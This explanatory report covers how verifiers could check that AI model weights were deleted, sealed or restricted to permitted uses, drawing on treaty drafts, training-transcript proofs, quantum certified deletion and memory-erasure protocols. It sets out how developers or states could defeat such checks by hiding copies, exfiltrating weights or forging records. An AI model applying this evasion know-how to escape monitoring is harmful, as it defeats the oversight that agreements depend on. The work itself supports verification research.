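# Verifying that AI model weights were deleted, sealed or used only for permitted purposes

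## What has to be checked, and who has to be convinced

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model, so an agreement that halts or restricts a dangerous model must specify what happens to the file. The owner can delete it, lock it away, or keep running it only for a short list of permitted uses. Someone outside then has to check that the owner has done so, which is difficult because the file emits no radiation, takes up little space and can be copied perfectly.

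### Weights and their copies

A present-day AI model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, which are set during training, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a global halt to the development of AI smarter than humans at everything. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. The largest models whose developers have published the weights are roughly that size.

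Even an honest developer ordered to delete a model would first have to find every copy, and there is never just one. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Some of the chips fail along the way, so the training software saves a copy of the model (a "checkpoint") at intervals, and each late checkpoint is itself a working model. Engineers then make variants of the finished model, some tuned for conversation and some compressed by rounding the weights to fewer digits. To serve customers, the company loads the weights into the memory of every group of chips that handles requests, usually in several data centers and often on machines that belong to a cloud provider. There are also backups.

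The difference between training a model and running it matters for almost everything that follows. During training, the chips process an enormous amount of data, adjust the weights after each batch, and constantly exchange those adjustments with one another. Running the model, which engineers call inference, only requires the chips to read a request and produce an output, without changing the weights.

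Figures from Scher and colleagues show that the two also differ in scale. Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took three times that many. But the same sixteen chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough to hold a terabyte of weights with some room for working data. They could start running a model that size the same day.

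Measures that police training do little to stop someone from running a model. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves while limiting their outside connection to a bandwidth too low for training updates but high enough for text. The group could then contribute little to a large training run spread over many sites, but it could still run a forbidden model continuously.

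### The three claims

The *prover* is the party that holds the model and says it has complied. The *verifier* is the party that checks this without taking the prover's word for it. A *declared copy* of the model is one the prover has told the verifier about, and any other is a *hidden copy*. The verifier wants to know whether the prover's declaration is *correct* and *complete*. Nuclear inspectors use these terms to mean that everything in a declaration is true and that it leaves nothing out.

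*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way for AI chips. The verifier has to establish that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and, separately, that there are no undeclared uses in known or secret data centers. The framework covers activity on thousands of chips over several months. The division fits weights less well, because weights can be stored without using any AI chips.

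A claim of **deletion** is true if every declared copy is gone and no hidden copy exists. Checking the first condition requires defining what counts as a copy. A version with rounded weights, or one tuned for an hour on new examples, no longer matches the original file but performs much the same. An order that names one exact file would not cover these versions. No known method can rule out hidden copies.

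A claim of **sealing** is true if the locked copy is untouched and is the only one. Untouched means that the file is the model in question, rather than a weaker model or a terabyte of random numbers, and that nobody has altered or read it since it was locked. Inspecting the file can't show whether someone has copied it, because copying leaves it unchanged.

Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals to limit AI development envision an eventual end, since broad restrictions also forgo the technology's benefits. A prover that expects to want its model back will presumably agree more readily to seal it than to delete it. But sealing gives the verifier less warning time, because a sealed model can be used again the day the seal is broken, while a deleted one must be retrained first.

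A claim of **permitted use** is true if the verifier knows of every running copy and every use of each copy is on the agreed list. Scher and Thiergart say inference is difficult to monitor because the verifier has to know about all of it. One approach they find promising is to combine security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving a data center with close monitoring of that data center.

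The other half of the claim requires the verifier to judge content. A chemistry question from a student and one from a weapons maker can look alike in a log. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify whether anyone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. They expect verifying what existing AIs do to get harder as models improve, and perhaps to become impossible.

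One hidden copy of the weights is enough to defeat all three claims. A prover who keeps one can still show the inspector a genuinely empty disk, an unbroken seal or an accurate log with no violations.

### When cheating pays

Few verification schemes could stop a prover that does not care about exposure. Most designs assume a milder opponent, a *covert adversary*, which will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Scher and colleagues apply this idea to security mechanisms built into chips. They cite an earlier report by Aarne and colleagues, which considers capable states that may try to break the mechanisms but would face major consequences if caught, and estimates that ideal mechanisms for that case need two to five years of development.

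A simple rule describes when such a party behaves. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *C* the cost to the cheat of being caught, and *G* the gain from cheating. The threat deters if

*p* × *C* > *G*.

How reliable a test must be depends on the penalty for being caught. If the penalty is twenty times what the cheat stands to gain, even a weak test can be worth having, because any chance of detection above five percent makes cheating a loss on average. If the penalty only equals the gain, an excellent test may achieve nothing, because even a cheat who is certain to be caught ends up no worse off than before.

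With model weights, all three terms are less favorable to the verifier. The first is the gain from keeping a spare copy. A copy costs almost nothing to store and is worth most if the agreement collapses or the other side turns out to have kept one too, so a prover may keep one out of fear as much as ambition.

Deterrence depends on the prover's own estimate of the chance of detection, so a verifier can deter with informants and intelligence sources whose reach the prover does not know. The prover also has to keep the secret for as long as the agreement lasts. If each year brings an independent five percent chance of exposure, the chance over ten years is about forty percent. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because an inspection method that cannot find a drive in a safe will keep missing it however often it is repeated.

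The penalty for violations also matters. Finke considers a deliberately pessimistic case in which no signatory can switch off another's AI chips, and concludes that only minor material factors would bind the great powers. Their main reason to comply would be the damage a violation would do to their reputation. Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trade with each other, which is uncertain. MIRI's draft seeks much harsher penalties for anyone found working toward superintelligence, starting with sanctions and visa bans and allowing sabotage and military strikes as a last resort.

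### A company and its regulator, or two rival states

The same test can give very different amounts of confidence depending on who is checking whom. A company checked by its own government is subject to that government's courts and police. A regulator with the right powers can demand records, search premises, question staff under oath and protect whistleblowers. It can also threaten the company with fines or closure, and its managers with prison, so *C* is large and fairly predictable. If the regulator needs to inspect the weights themselves, it can require the company to produce them.

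Most of this is unavailable between rival states. The prover runs the courts and the police, has military sites closed to foreigners, and can make talking a crime. Inspection also becomes a threat to the prover, since an inspector who can read the weights can steal them. Baker and colleagues therefore consider only methods that could keep models, data and code confidential and still work against a state determined to conceal a violation. A test that requires handing the weights to the verifier may suit a regulator but be useless between Washington and Beijing.

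Scher and colleagues' ratings of methods for finding AI chips show the same divide. They rate sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers, as very useful for a government hunting small clusters at home, but give them no mark for international verification. They rate whistleblower programs as somewhat useful at home and very useful abroad, where foreign inspectors have few other means of access.

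Their terms for surprise inspections show how much control a state can keep. The host country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving it. Weights could still be sent out over a network, and a ten-gigabit line can carry a terabyte in under fifteen minutes. Each inspection also needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country can veto inspections on its own soil.

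Scher and Thiergart write mainly about the harder case, in which well-resourced states try to subvert the checks, though they expect many of the same mechanisms to work for domestic rules. They also say that checking domestic rules might be enough for a while if export controls on chips and very strong security around weights preserved the American lead, because the US government could then control the most advanced development by regulating its own companies.

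### What the proposals provide for models that already exist

MIRI's draft is the most fully worked out text of an agreement to stop the AI race. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, gathers AI chips into monitored facilities and restricts research into better training methods. Models that predate the agreement may keep running, and the only special limit on them is that nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers have openly released the weights of many of these models, and Scher and colleagues accept that preventing their use is not feasible. None of the three claims, that the weights were deleted, sealed or used only for permitted purposes, could ever be true of an openly released model.

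None of the draft's fifteen articles requires weights to be deleted or sealed. By contrast, a party that scraps an AI chip must do so under supervision and obtain a destruction certificate. A party that discovers an illegal training run must report and halt it, but the draft has no rule for the weights the run has already produced. A state that withdraws must give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them, but it may keep its model files. The draft could even add copies of weights, because the coalition's technical body can ask for checkpoints from the medium-sized training runs it monitors.

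The silence follows from the premise that the halt will come before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, which is what Scher and colleagues want. They acknowledge that once such a model exists, controls would have to be more invasive and cover inference as well as training. As of August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to speed the arrival of superintelligence by much. Models have become far more capable since. If a model that is dangerous to run exists before the halt, the draft's chip rules offer little protection, because they exempt clusters of up to sixteen H100s from monitoring, and sixteen H100s can run a terabyte model.

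An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same cap on further training of older models and also has no provisions on deleting or sealing them. It would have a central international agency verify compliance, whereas the later draft leaves most of that work to the United States and China and their intelligence services.

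The other proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast scenario *AI 2027*. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a reader's account, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, countries declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily pauses new training runs, probably by verifying that chips run only inference. Existing models would thus fall under the third claim, permitted use, and the monitoring scheme relies on a list of approved weights and approved code for running them. The plan also includes preserving weights instead of deleting them, as one of several measures for the welfare of AI systems.

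A copy that is not on the list could still run on chips that inspectors fail to find. Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it, would send all new and existing chips to secure data centers that both countries audit. Suppose, for illustration, that the search for existing chips missed one in a hundred. For every million existing chips, 10,000 would then be outside those data centers. That is a small number for a secret training program compared with the declared total, but at sixteen chips per copy, it is enough to run more than 600 copies of a hidden one-terabyte model.

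## Theory: why absence is harder to prove than training

Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with training, partly because training is easier to prove. A developer that trained a model as it says it did can support that claim with evidence that is very hard to fake. No comparable evidence exists for the claim that a file is gone, and better engineering alone would not provide it.

### Proving that a training run happened as described

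The basic design for verifying training comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). It relies on training being nearly deterministic, which means that the same starting weights, settings and data, in the same order, lead to nearly the same result. The prover keeps a *training transcript* of the data, the settings and the checkpoints saved along the way. During the run, software built into each chip copies the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and stores a *hash commitment* to them, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the weights but exposes any later change. Afterwards, the verifier collects fingerprints from some of the chips, asks for the transcript of the run that produced those weights, and recomputes a few stretches between consecutive checkpoints. If the results match, those stretches are genuine.

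Recomputing everything would take as much compute as the original run, so the verifier can only sample, and a forger will try to exploit that. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) say that a good test must, with high probability, pass an honest transcript and fail any forgery that is feasible to compute. The simplest forgery is a transcript that starts from the finished weights and takes no training steps, since the verifier then has nothing to recompute and the end result is correct. Choi and colleagues block this by deriving the random starting weights and the order of the data from the dataset, so that the prover cannot choose them.

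Choi and colleagues also found a way to catch invented checkpoints with little computation. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just been trained on better than similar examples it has not, and a verifier can look for this effect at every checkpoint using a small sample of the data. The verifier then needs to recompute only the suspicious stretches of training. In tests on small language models, the checks took as little as 1.3 percent of the computation of the original run. They do not claim that their tests would catch every forger. Their verifier also has access to the data and the weights, which a regulator might be able to arrange but a rival state would not.

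*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system meant to close both gaps. The trainer's computer records a fingerprint of the weights at every update, in a signed chain where each record depends on all the earlier ones. It then replays about one percent of the updates, chosen at random. If a cheat slips in *k* false updates, the chance that the replays miss all of them is about 0.99 to the power *k*, which is 37 percent for 100 false updates and 1 percent for 460. On models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system caught nearly all meaningful tampering with the training data. In the main tests it added at most 19 percent to the training time and 11 percent to the memory used. But the fast version depends on a scrambled program running on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter that program. This assumption is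 reasonable for their purpose of making research results trustworthy, but much less reasonable against an intelligence agency.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes using such proofs for large training runs. The prover commits to the model's design, data and starting weights, publishes fingerprints of intermediate results at every step, and then answers random challenges. Inspectors also install devices on the network cables to fingerprint the traffic between machines. Without these devices, all the evidence would come from the prover, who could make up consistent records of a computation that never happened. The paper estimates that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a run the size of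 Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and that a working prototype would take about three years. It lists thirteen unsolved problems, and the design does not yet cover two techniques common in leading models, reinforcement learning and "mixture of experts" (in which only part of the model handles each piece of text).

With any of these methods, one good transcript is enough to establish that a particular model came from a particular run. Verifying an agreement also requires showing that no *forbidden* run took place, which means proving an absence. Shavit proposes accounting for how the chips were used over time. A chip used for a permitted run throughout January cannot have been used for a secret one that month, so proving which runs took place helps show that a banned run did not. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting", in which the prover has to show that too few unexplained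 chip-hours remain for a violation.

Sampling can detect a large training run because the run involves many chips. Shavit calculates that a run of about 10²⁶ operations, spread over a year, would occupy some 4,000 H100s. If the prover owns 100,000 chips, inspecting about 60 of them a year would expose the run with 90 percent probability. To find a copy of a finished model running on sixteen of those chips with the same confidence, inspectors would need to check more than 14,000. If the copy were stored on a drive in somebody's desk, inspecting all 100,000 chips would not reveal it. Shavit acknowledges that once a model exists, its weights can spread undetectably.

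### Why no transcript can show that a copy is gone

Even the best possible deletion test cannot distinguish a prover who deleted a model from one who hid a copy first. In such a test, the verifier sends challenges and the prover answers them, and an honest prover who has deleted the model might pass 99 percent of the time. A cheat can copy the file to a portable drive, put the drive in a safe, and then do exactly what the honest prover does by deleting the same files, handing over the same logs and giving the same answers. The verifier receives the same evidence from both, so the cheat also passes 99 percent of the time. Asking more questions does not help, because the cheat can answer each one as the honest prover would.

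Forging a training transcript is much harder than falsely claiming to have deleted weights, because a convincing chain of checkpoints takes real work to produce. Proving deletion means showing that one lacks an ability, which is harder than showing that one has it. People can prove that they know a phone number by dialing it, but they can't prove that they have forgotten it, because someone pretending to have forgotten would behave the same way.

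This argument applies only to evidence that would look the same whether or not the prover had kept a copy. It does not rule out a test that fills the space where a copy would be, which a verifier can use to check that one known machine has been wiped. It also does not rule out evidence from elsewhere, such as an informant or a camera that was already running when somebody plugged in a drive. The argument also assumes that copying leaves the original unchanged, which is true of every ordinary file but not of all information.

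### The quantum exception

Returning an encrypted file proves nothing, because the borrower may have copied it and may get the key later. But someone who borrows a locked safe, never has the key, and returns it unopened can no longer read what is inside. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) uses this comparison to introduce a scheme in which digital data behaves more like the safe. The scheme works because an unknown quantum state cannot, in general, be copied.

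In simplified form, the sender prepares a long row of particles, such as photons, each carrying one random bit. The sender prepares each particle in one of two ways, A or B, and keeps the choice secret. Measuring a particle in the matching way reveals its bit, but measuring it in the other way gives a random answer and destroys the bit. The sender uses the A bits to scramble the message, so nobody can read it without them, and the B bits as a check.

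To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle the B way and sends back the results as an ordinary list of zeros and ones. If the results match the sender's record of the B bits, the recipient must have measured almost everything the B way, which destroyed the A bits. A cheat who measured everything the A way to keep the message would have to guess the B bits. The chance of guessing 100 B bits correctly is less than one in 10³⁰.

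A cheat might also try something in between, and Broadbent and Islam cover such cases with a form of the uncertainty principle. Up to a small error term,

*H*min(*X* | *E*) + *H*max(*Z* | *Z′*) ≥ *n*.

Here *n* is the number of particles, *X* is what measuring them the A way would give, and *Z* is what measuring them the B way would give. *E* is everything the cheat has kept, and *Z′* is the list of answers. Each *H* measures, in bits, how much remains unknown. If the answers are good, the second term is small, so the first must be large, and the cheat knows too little about *X* to recover the message even with the key.

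*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) reports a laboratory demonstration of certified deletion with photons, and *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes a version in which only the party storing the data needs quantum equipment. The number of particles required is still a serious obstacle. Earlier schemes meeting the strictest standard definition needed many particles for each bit of data, and the number grew with the level of security. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to little more than one per bit for long messages. A terabyte of weights would still need about eight trillion particles, all kept in a delicate state until deletion, which is far beyond any existing quantum memory.

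The scheme's main problem, which a bigger quantum memory would not solve, is that it protects the wrong party. It assures the owner of some data that a recipient, who could never read it, has given it up. An AI developer that claims to have deleted a model is itself the owner, and has been using the weights as ordinary numbers on ordinary chips since it produced them. Broadbent and Islam point out that anyone who holds the key and the encrypted data at the same time could read the data and still produce a valid certificate of deletion. A developer could turn one copy of a model into a quantum state and prove that this state is gone, but the proof would not cover the original file.

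Chung and colleagues' method also extends to "secure software leasing", in which a customer receives a program as a quantum state and later proves that it has given the program up. A government that lends a model to an ally might one day use this to get the model back, but it would do nothing about the lender's own copy. For ordinary data, Chung and colleagues repeat the standard conclusion that proof of deletion is impossible.

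### What a search could find

If the prover's evidence is inconclusive, the verifier has to search, and a training run is much easier to find than a copy of the weights. An AI chip such as the H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, after allowing for time lost to waiting and communication. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days.

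That many chips would draw about 29 megawatts, based on the rule of thumb in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centers above 10 megawatts, mainly because their large cooling plants look out of place on buildings of that size. They cite an image-recognition program that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below it.

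Inspectors can detect training at a declared site if they can put a meter on its power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter taking at least two readings per second was enough to tell training from ordinary use of a model. For most of the methods of disguising training that the study tested, its detector flagged at least three quarters of five-minute windows. A day has 288 such windows, and the operator of a secret run would have to avoid detection for months.

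A one-terabyte file crosses a 100-gigabit link in 80 seconds. It can then be stored on an unplugged drive, which uses no measurable power and needs no cooling plant that could be photographed. Running the model also takes little equipment. A server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough for the weights, and draws about 8 kilowatts by the same rule of thumb. Koopmanschap and Barten note that even 100 chips fit into a 12-meter container, with cooling units of a kind found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

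This comparison somewhat overstates how easy it is to find training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state that tried seriously to conceal a site might hide one with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Training runs are also getting smaller for a given level of ability. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), called this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power in *backslashN's Shortform*. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 2,900 chips for 100 days and about 3 megawatts, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. If the trend continues, proving the absence of training will become harder too, although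 a few thousand chips running for months will always leave more evidence than a copy of the weights on a drive in a safe.

### What a clean search is worth

Suppose inspectors search for a hidden copy and find nothing. How much safer should the verifier feel? Let *p* now stand for the chance, before the search, that a hidden copy exists, and let *d* be the chance that the search would find the copy if there were one. Assuming that the search never raises a false alarm, the chance that a copy exists after a clean search is

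*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If 200 of 1,000 provers have kept a copy, *p* is 20 percent. A search with *d* = 30 percent exposes 60 of them and leaves 140 cheats among the 940 provers who pass. That is about 15 percent, only slightly below the original 20 percent. With *d* = 90 percent, the search exposes 180 cheats and leaves 20 among the 820 who pass, or about 2.4 percent.

| Chance of a hidden copy before the search | After a clean search, *d* = 30% | After a clean search, *d* = 90% | After a clean search, *d* = 99% |
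|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 15% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 41% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

To reduce the chance of a hidden copy from 20 percent to 1 percent, a verifier needs a search that would find such a copy about 96 percent of the time. That detection rate, *d*, seems hard to reach. Suppose that half of all cheaters would run their copy and half would only store it, and that inspectors can find 60 percent of the running copies but none of the stored ones. Then *d* is 30 percent. Even if inspectors found every running copy, *d* would rise only to 50 percent, and the chance of a hidden copy after a search that found nothing would still be 11 percent.

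Finding the stored copies depends almost entirely on people talking. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller facilities also leave fewer such traces because they employ fewer people, and hiding a drive may take only one person. Nobody has measured *d* for such a search. The closest evidence comes from past weapons inspections where the truth later came out.

Several weak searches can together be as informative as a strong one if they fail for different reasons. If *d* is the chance that a search would find an existing hidden copy, a search that finds nothing multiplies the odds of a hidden copy by 1 − *d*. Three independent searches with *d* = 30 percent therefore lower a starting chance of 20 percent to about 8 percent. It takes seven such searches to lower the odds more than a single search with *d* = 90 percent. Interviews, financial records and intercepted messages might be independent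 enough to count as separate searches.

The starting value *p* is a judgment about the other side's motives, and governments will disagree about it. After the same clean search with *d* = 90 percent, a government that started at 5 percent would still see a risk of about one in 200, while one that started at 50 percent would see a risk of about one in 11. The first might be ready to sign an agreement that the second probably would not sign.

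### The case for continued monitoring

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, asks which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI later, and lists the creation of a "catastrophically dangerous" model among those that are almost impossible to reverse. The term covers models that could directly cause a catastrophe, help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

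Barnett argues that deleting the model would not undo its creation, because even a government that deleted it thoroughly might be unable to prove this to other states. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training process would not prove deletion, since someone might reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off, and the developer is far better placed to do so than an outside thief. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

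Barnett therefore argues that once a dangerous model exists, governments should at least set up lasting monitoring of what the developer runs on its chips and whether weights leave its premises. Barnett concedes that this may still fail, because the weights may have left before the monitoring began, and concludes that governments should prevent such models from being trained.

Watching for use of a hidden copy has an advantage over searching for the file, because a stored copy does no harm until somebody runs it. The uses that worry Barnett most, such as automating AI research, would probably require many copies at once. A thousand eight-chip servers draw about 8 megawatts, which is close to the size that satellites can spot. Monitoring might therefore catch a hidden copy once someone used it on a large scale, even if the search for the file had failed. But a copy can also run on a single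 server, and Barnett admits that monitoring every cluster of that size may be prohibitively difficult, so monitoring would help much less against a model that is dangerous at that scale.

### When deletion could be verified after all

The impossibility argument assumes that a cheating prover had a chance to copy the weights unobserved. Suppose instead that inspectors were present before training began, the whole run took place at one site, and nothing the size of the weights could leave without their noticing. The prover would then have to show only that no copy left the site between two dates, which inspectors can check, rather than that no copy exists on any drive in the world.

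Scher and Thiergart proposed keeping a model inside one secure, closely watched data center so that its use could be monitored. The same arrangement would provide most of what is required here. Inspectors would have to search people and equipment on the way out and limit outgoing network traffic. At a cap of ten kilobytes per second, for example, leaking a one-terabyte file would take more than three years. The search formula still applies, with *p* as the chance that the prover smuggled out a copy and *d* as the chance that the guards and meters would have caught it. A high *d* is much more plausible for one data center than for a whole country.

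Monitoring has to begin before the first useful checkpoint, when nobody knows how dangerous the model will be, so it would have to cover every large training run. The developer could not serve the model from other data centers or back it up with a cloud provider. Models already in wide commercial use do not meet these conditions, and no later inspection can change that. Barnett's point about physical signals also applies inside the monitored site, because the developer's own staff would be working next to the machines. They might smuggle out a compressed copy of the model, which would be easier to hide.

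For a future model trained under these conditions, though, deletion is a finite job because the inspectors know every machine and drive that entered the site. They can destroy each one or check that it has been wiped.

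## Bench tests: proving that a machine's memory has been overwritten

An inspector who trusts neither a machine nor its owner can check that the machine no longer holds a model by making it fill every location in its memory with random data. This leaves no room for the weights. Computer scientists call the test a *proof of secure erasure* and developed it to clear malicious software out of cheap sensors and other small devices. Engineers have since tried it on AI servers, where it looks practical for working memory but has problems with disks.

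### Filling the memory and asking for it back

The verifier must first establish how much memory the machine has, because the test cannot cover undeclared chips or drives. The machine then fills that memory with random numbers from the verifier, which cannot be compressed. If the verifier sent a terabyte of zeros instead, the prover could store a short description of them and use the remaining space for weights.

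Next, the verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen memory locations and times each answer. A prover that still stores weights in some of that memory doesn't have the numbers that should be there. It has to recompute them or fetch them from another device, so the verifier sets a time limit too short for either.

The number of questions needed is modest. If a cheat has kept a fraction *f* of the memory, each random question has a chance *f* of asking for a missing number, so the chance of surviving *r* questions is about

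(1 − *f*)^*r*.

Suppose a server with 1,128 gigabytes of memory still holds ten gigabytes of a model, so *f* is about 0.9 percent. Roughly 780 questions reduce the cheat's chance of passing to one in a thousand. At a millisecond each, they take less than a second. The harder problems are setting the right time limit and dealing with memory the machine cannot overwrite.

### From radio jamming to a stopwatch

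In 2010, Perito and Tsudik published the earliest protocol that needs no special hardware. A verifier sends the device enough random bits to fill its memory. The device must return a short fingerprint of the whole sequence, computed with a key made up of the last bits to arrive. It cannot start the calculation without the key, so it has to store all the earlier bits.

Malicious software could defeat this by forwarding the bits to an accomplice's computer, which would work out the fingerprint and send it back. Perito and Tsudik therefore jammed the radio signals of all other devices nearby. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objected that attackers can get around jamming, which may also be illegal on some radio bands. The paper instead assumes only that the accomplice is some minimum distance from the verifier, so that its help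 arrives too late. It proves that no protocol works if the accomplice can be arbitrarily close, but that one exists for any minimum distance above zero.

That proof gave no figure for a cheat's chance of passing. It also missed an attack in which the cheat throws away data that later questions can no longer reach. A later paper, *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw, Trujillo-Rasua and a fourth author, 2024), deals with both problems. It assumes that a cheat on the device, with limited memory, works with a distant cheat that has unlimited memory and computing power. The distant cheat may rearrange the device's memory before every question but cannot help between a question and its answer.

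For the protocol in which the verifier sends all the random numbers, Bursuc and colleagues prove that the two cheats pass with a probability of at most

(1 − *k*/*m*)^*r* + *m*(*m* + 1) / 2^*w*.

Here *m* is the number of blocks in the memory, *w* is the number of bits in each block, and *k* is slightly less than the number of blocks the cheats have kept for themselves. The formula has the same form as the simple one above, with a tiny extra term. *k* falls short of the true number by about one bit for each block in the memory, so with 32-byte blocks the proof gives little assurance about remnants smaller than 0.4 percent of the memory, or 4.4 gigabytes on the server in the example. Larger blocks would lower that threshold.

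### Seven protocols on three small devices

Sending a device enough random numbers to fill its memory is slow over a poor connection. In 2011, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs had the device compute the numbers from a short seed instead, although the computation time grew with the square of the memory size. Karvelas and Kiayias made the computation faster in 2014 but could prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. Karame and Li published a more efficient version of Perito and Tsudik's protocol in 2015.

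Nobody had compared these protocols on the same hardware until Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven of them on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers. A laptop about a meter away acted as the verifier, over Bluetooth. The table gives the total time each protocol took with the fastest hash function for that device. (A hash function turns any data into a short, unpredictable fingerprint.)

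| Protocol | What its designers proved | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | No formal proof | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| Karame and Li | No formal proof | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.3 s |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | Full erasure, isolated device | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 erased, isolated device | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
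| Bursuc and colleagues, numbers sent | 90% erased, distant accomplice allowed | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, numbers computed | 90% erased, distant accomplice allowed | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter computation | 90% erased, distant accomplice allowed | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

No protocol was best on every device. Sending the numbers worked well on the two devices with a simple Bluetooth module and badly on the CC2652, whose more elaborate Bluetooth software delayed every message. Protection against a distant accomplice took several seconds, partly because it required 71 timed questions. With that many questions, a device that passes is guaranteed to have erased 90 percent of its memory, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Guaranteeing that it had erased 99 percent would take hundreds of questions, which Gil-Pons and colleagues considered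 inefficient on such devices.

The experiment measured speed and involved no attackers. It erased a fixed block of memory rather than everything on the device, because larger blocks risked overwriting the program doing the erasing, which has to stay in memory during any such test. On these devices, that program took up between 274 bytes and 1.9 kilobytes. The fastest general software hash function needed another 21 to 25 kilobytes, more than the memory being erased.

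### Computing the numbers on the machine

A terabyte is 125 million times the size of the largest block in that comparison. Sending the random numbers for a rack of AI servers with 500 terabytes of memory and storage would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link, according to *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's account of 2026 tests by the engineering firm Amodo Design. Amodo instead had the machine compute its own numbers, using a method from Bursuc and colleagues.

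The method treats the memory as a numbered list of locations. The value stored at location *n*, called its label, is

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n* ‖ *L*(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*p*ₖ)),

where *H* is a hash function, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are certain earlier locations, and ‖ means that the values are joined end to end. A location with no predecessors gets the label *H*(*n*). Mathematicians call such a structure a directed acyclic graph, because the links all run forward and never form a loop. The verifier sends a fresh seed for each test, so the prover cannot prepare the labels in advance. The verifier works out the labels it intends to ask about but does not have to store the rest.

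All this data can be recomputed from the short seed, so a cheat could leave some labels out and recompute them when asked. Some are easy to recompute, and the first takes a single hash. The protocol therefore stores and checks only "robust" labels, each of which depends on a long chain of others. The chains have to stay long even if the cheat has stored many of the labels along the way, and Bursuc and colleagues designed a graph with this property. Extra processors do not help much with a chain, because each hash depends on the result of the one before.

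Let *q* be the number of hashes a cheater can compute within the time limit, and γ the smallest number needed to rebuild a missing robust label. The test is secure against recomputation if

*q* < γ.

Amodo's main processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second. With a time limit of one millisecond, *q* is 40,900. The graph requires γ to be a power of two, so Amodo chose the next one up, 65,536. The margin is narrow, since hardware 1.6 times as fast would be enough to cheat. But samdorey regards one millisecond as a safe overestimate, because reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast network equipment adds only microseconds. A limit of 100 microseconds would reduce *q* to about 4,090 and widen the margin to a factor of 16.

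A server contains graphics chips (GPUs) and ordinary processors, and either might be used to rebuild labels missing from the other's memory. Amodo gave each type of chip its own hash function, chosen to run fast on that type and slower on the other.

### From 61 hours to 43 minutes

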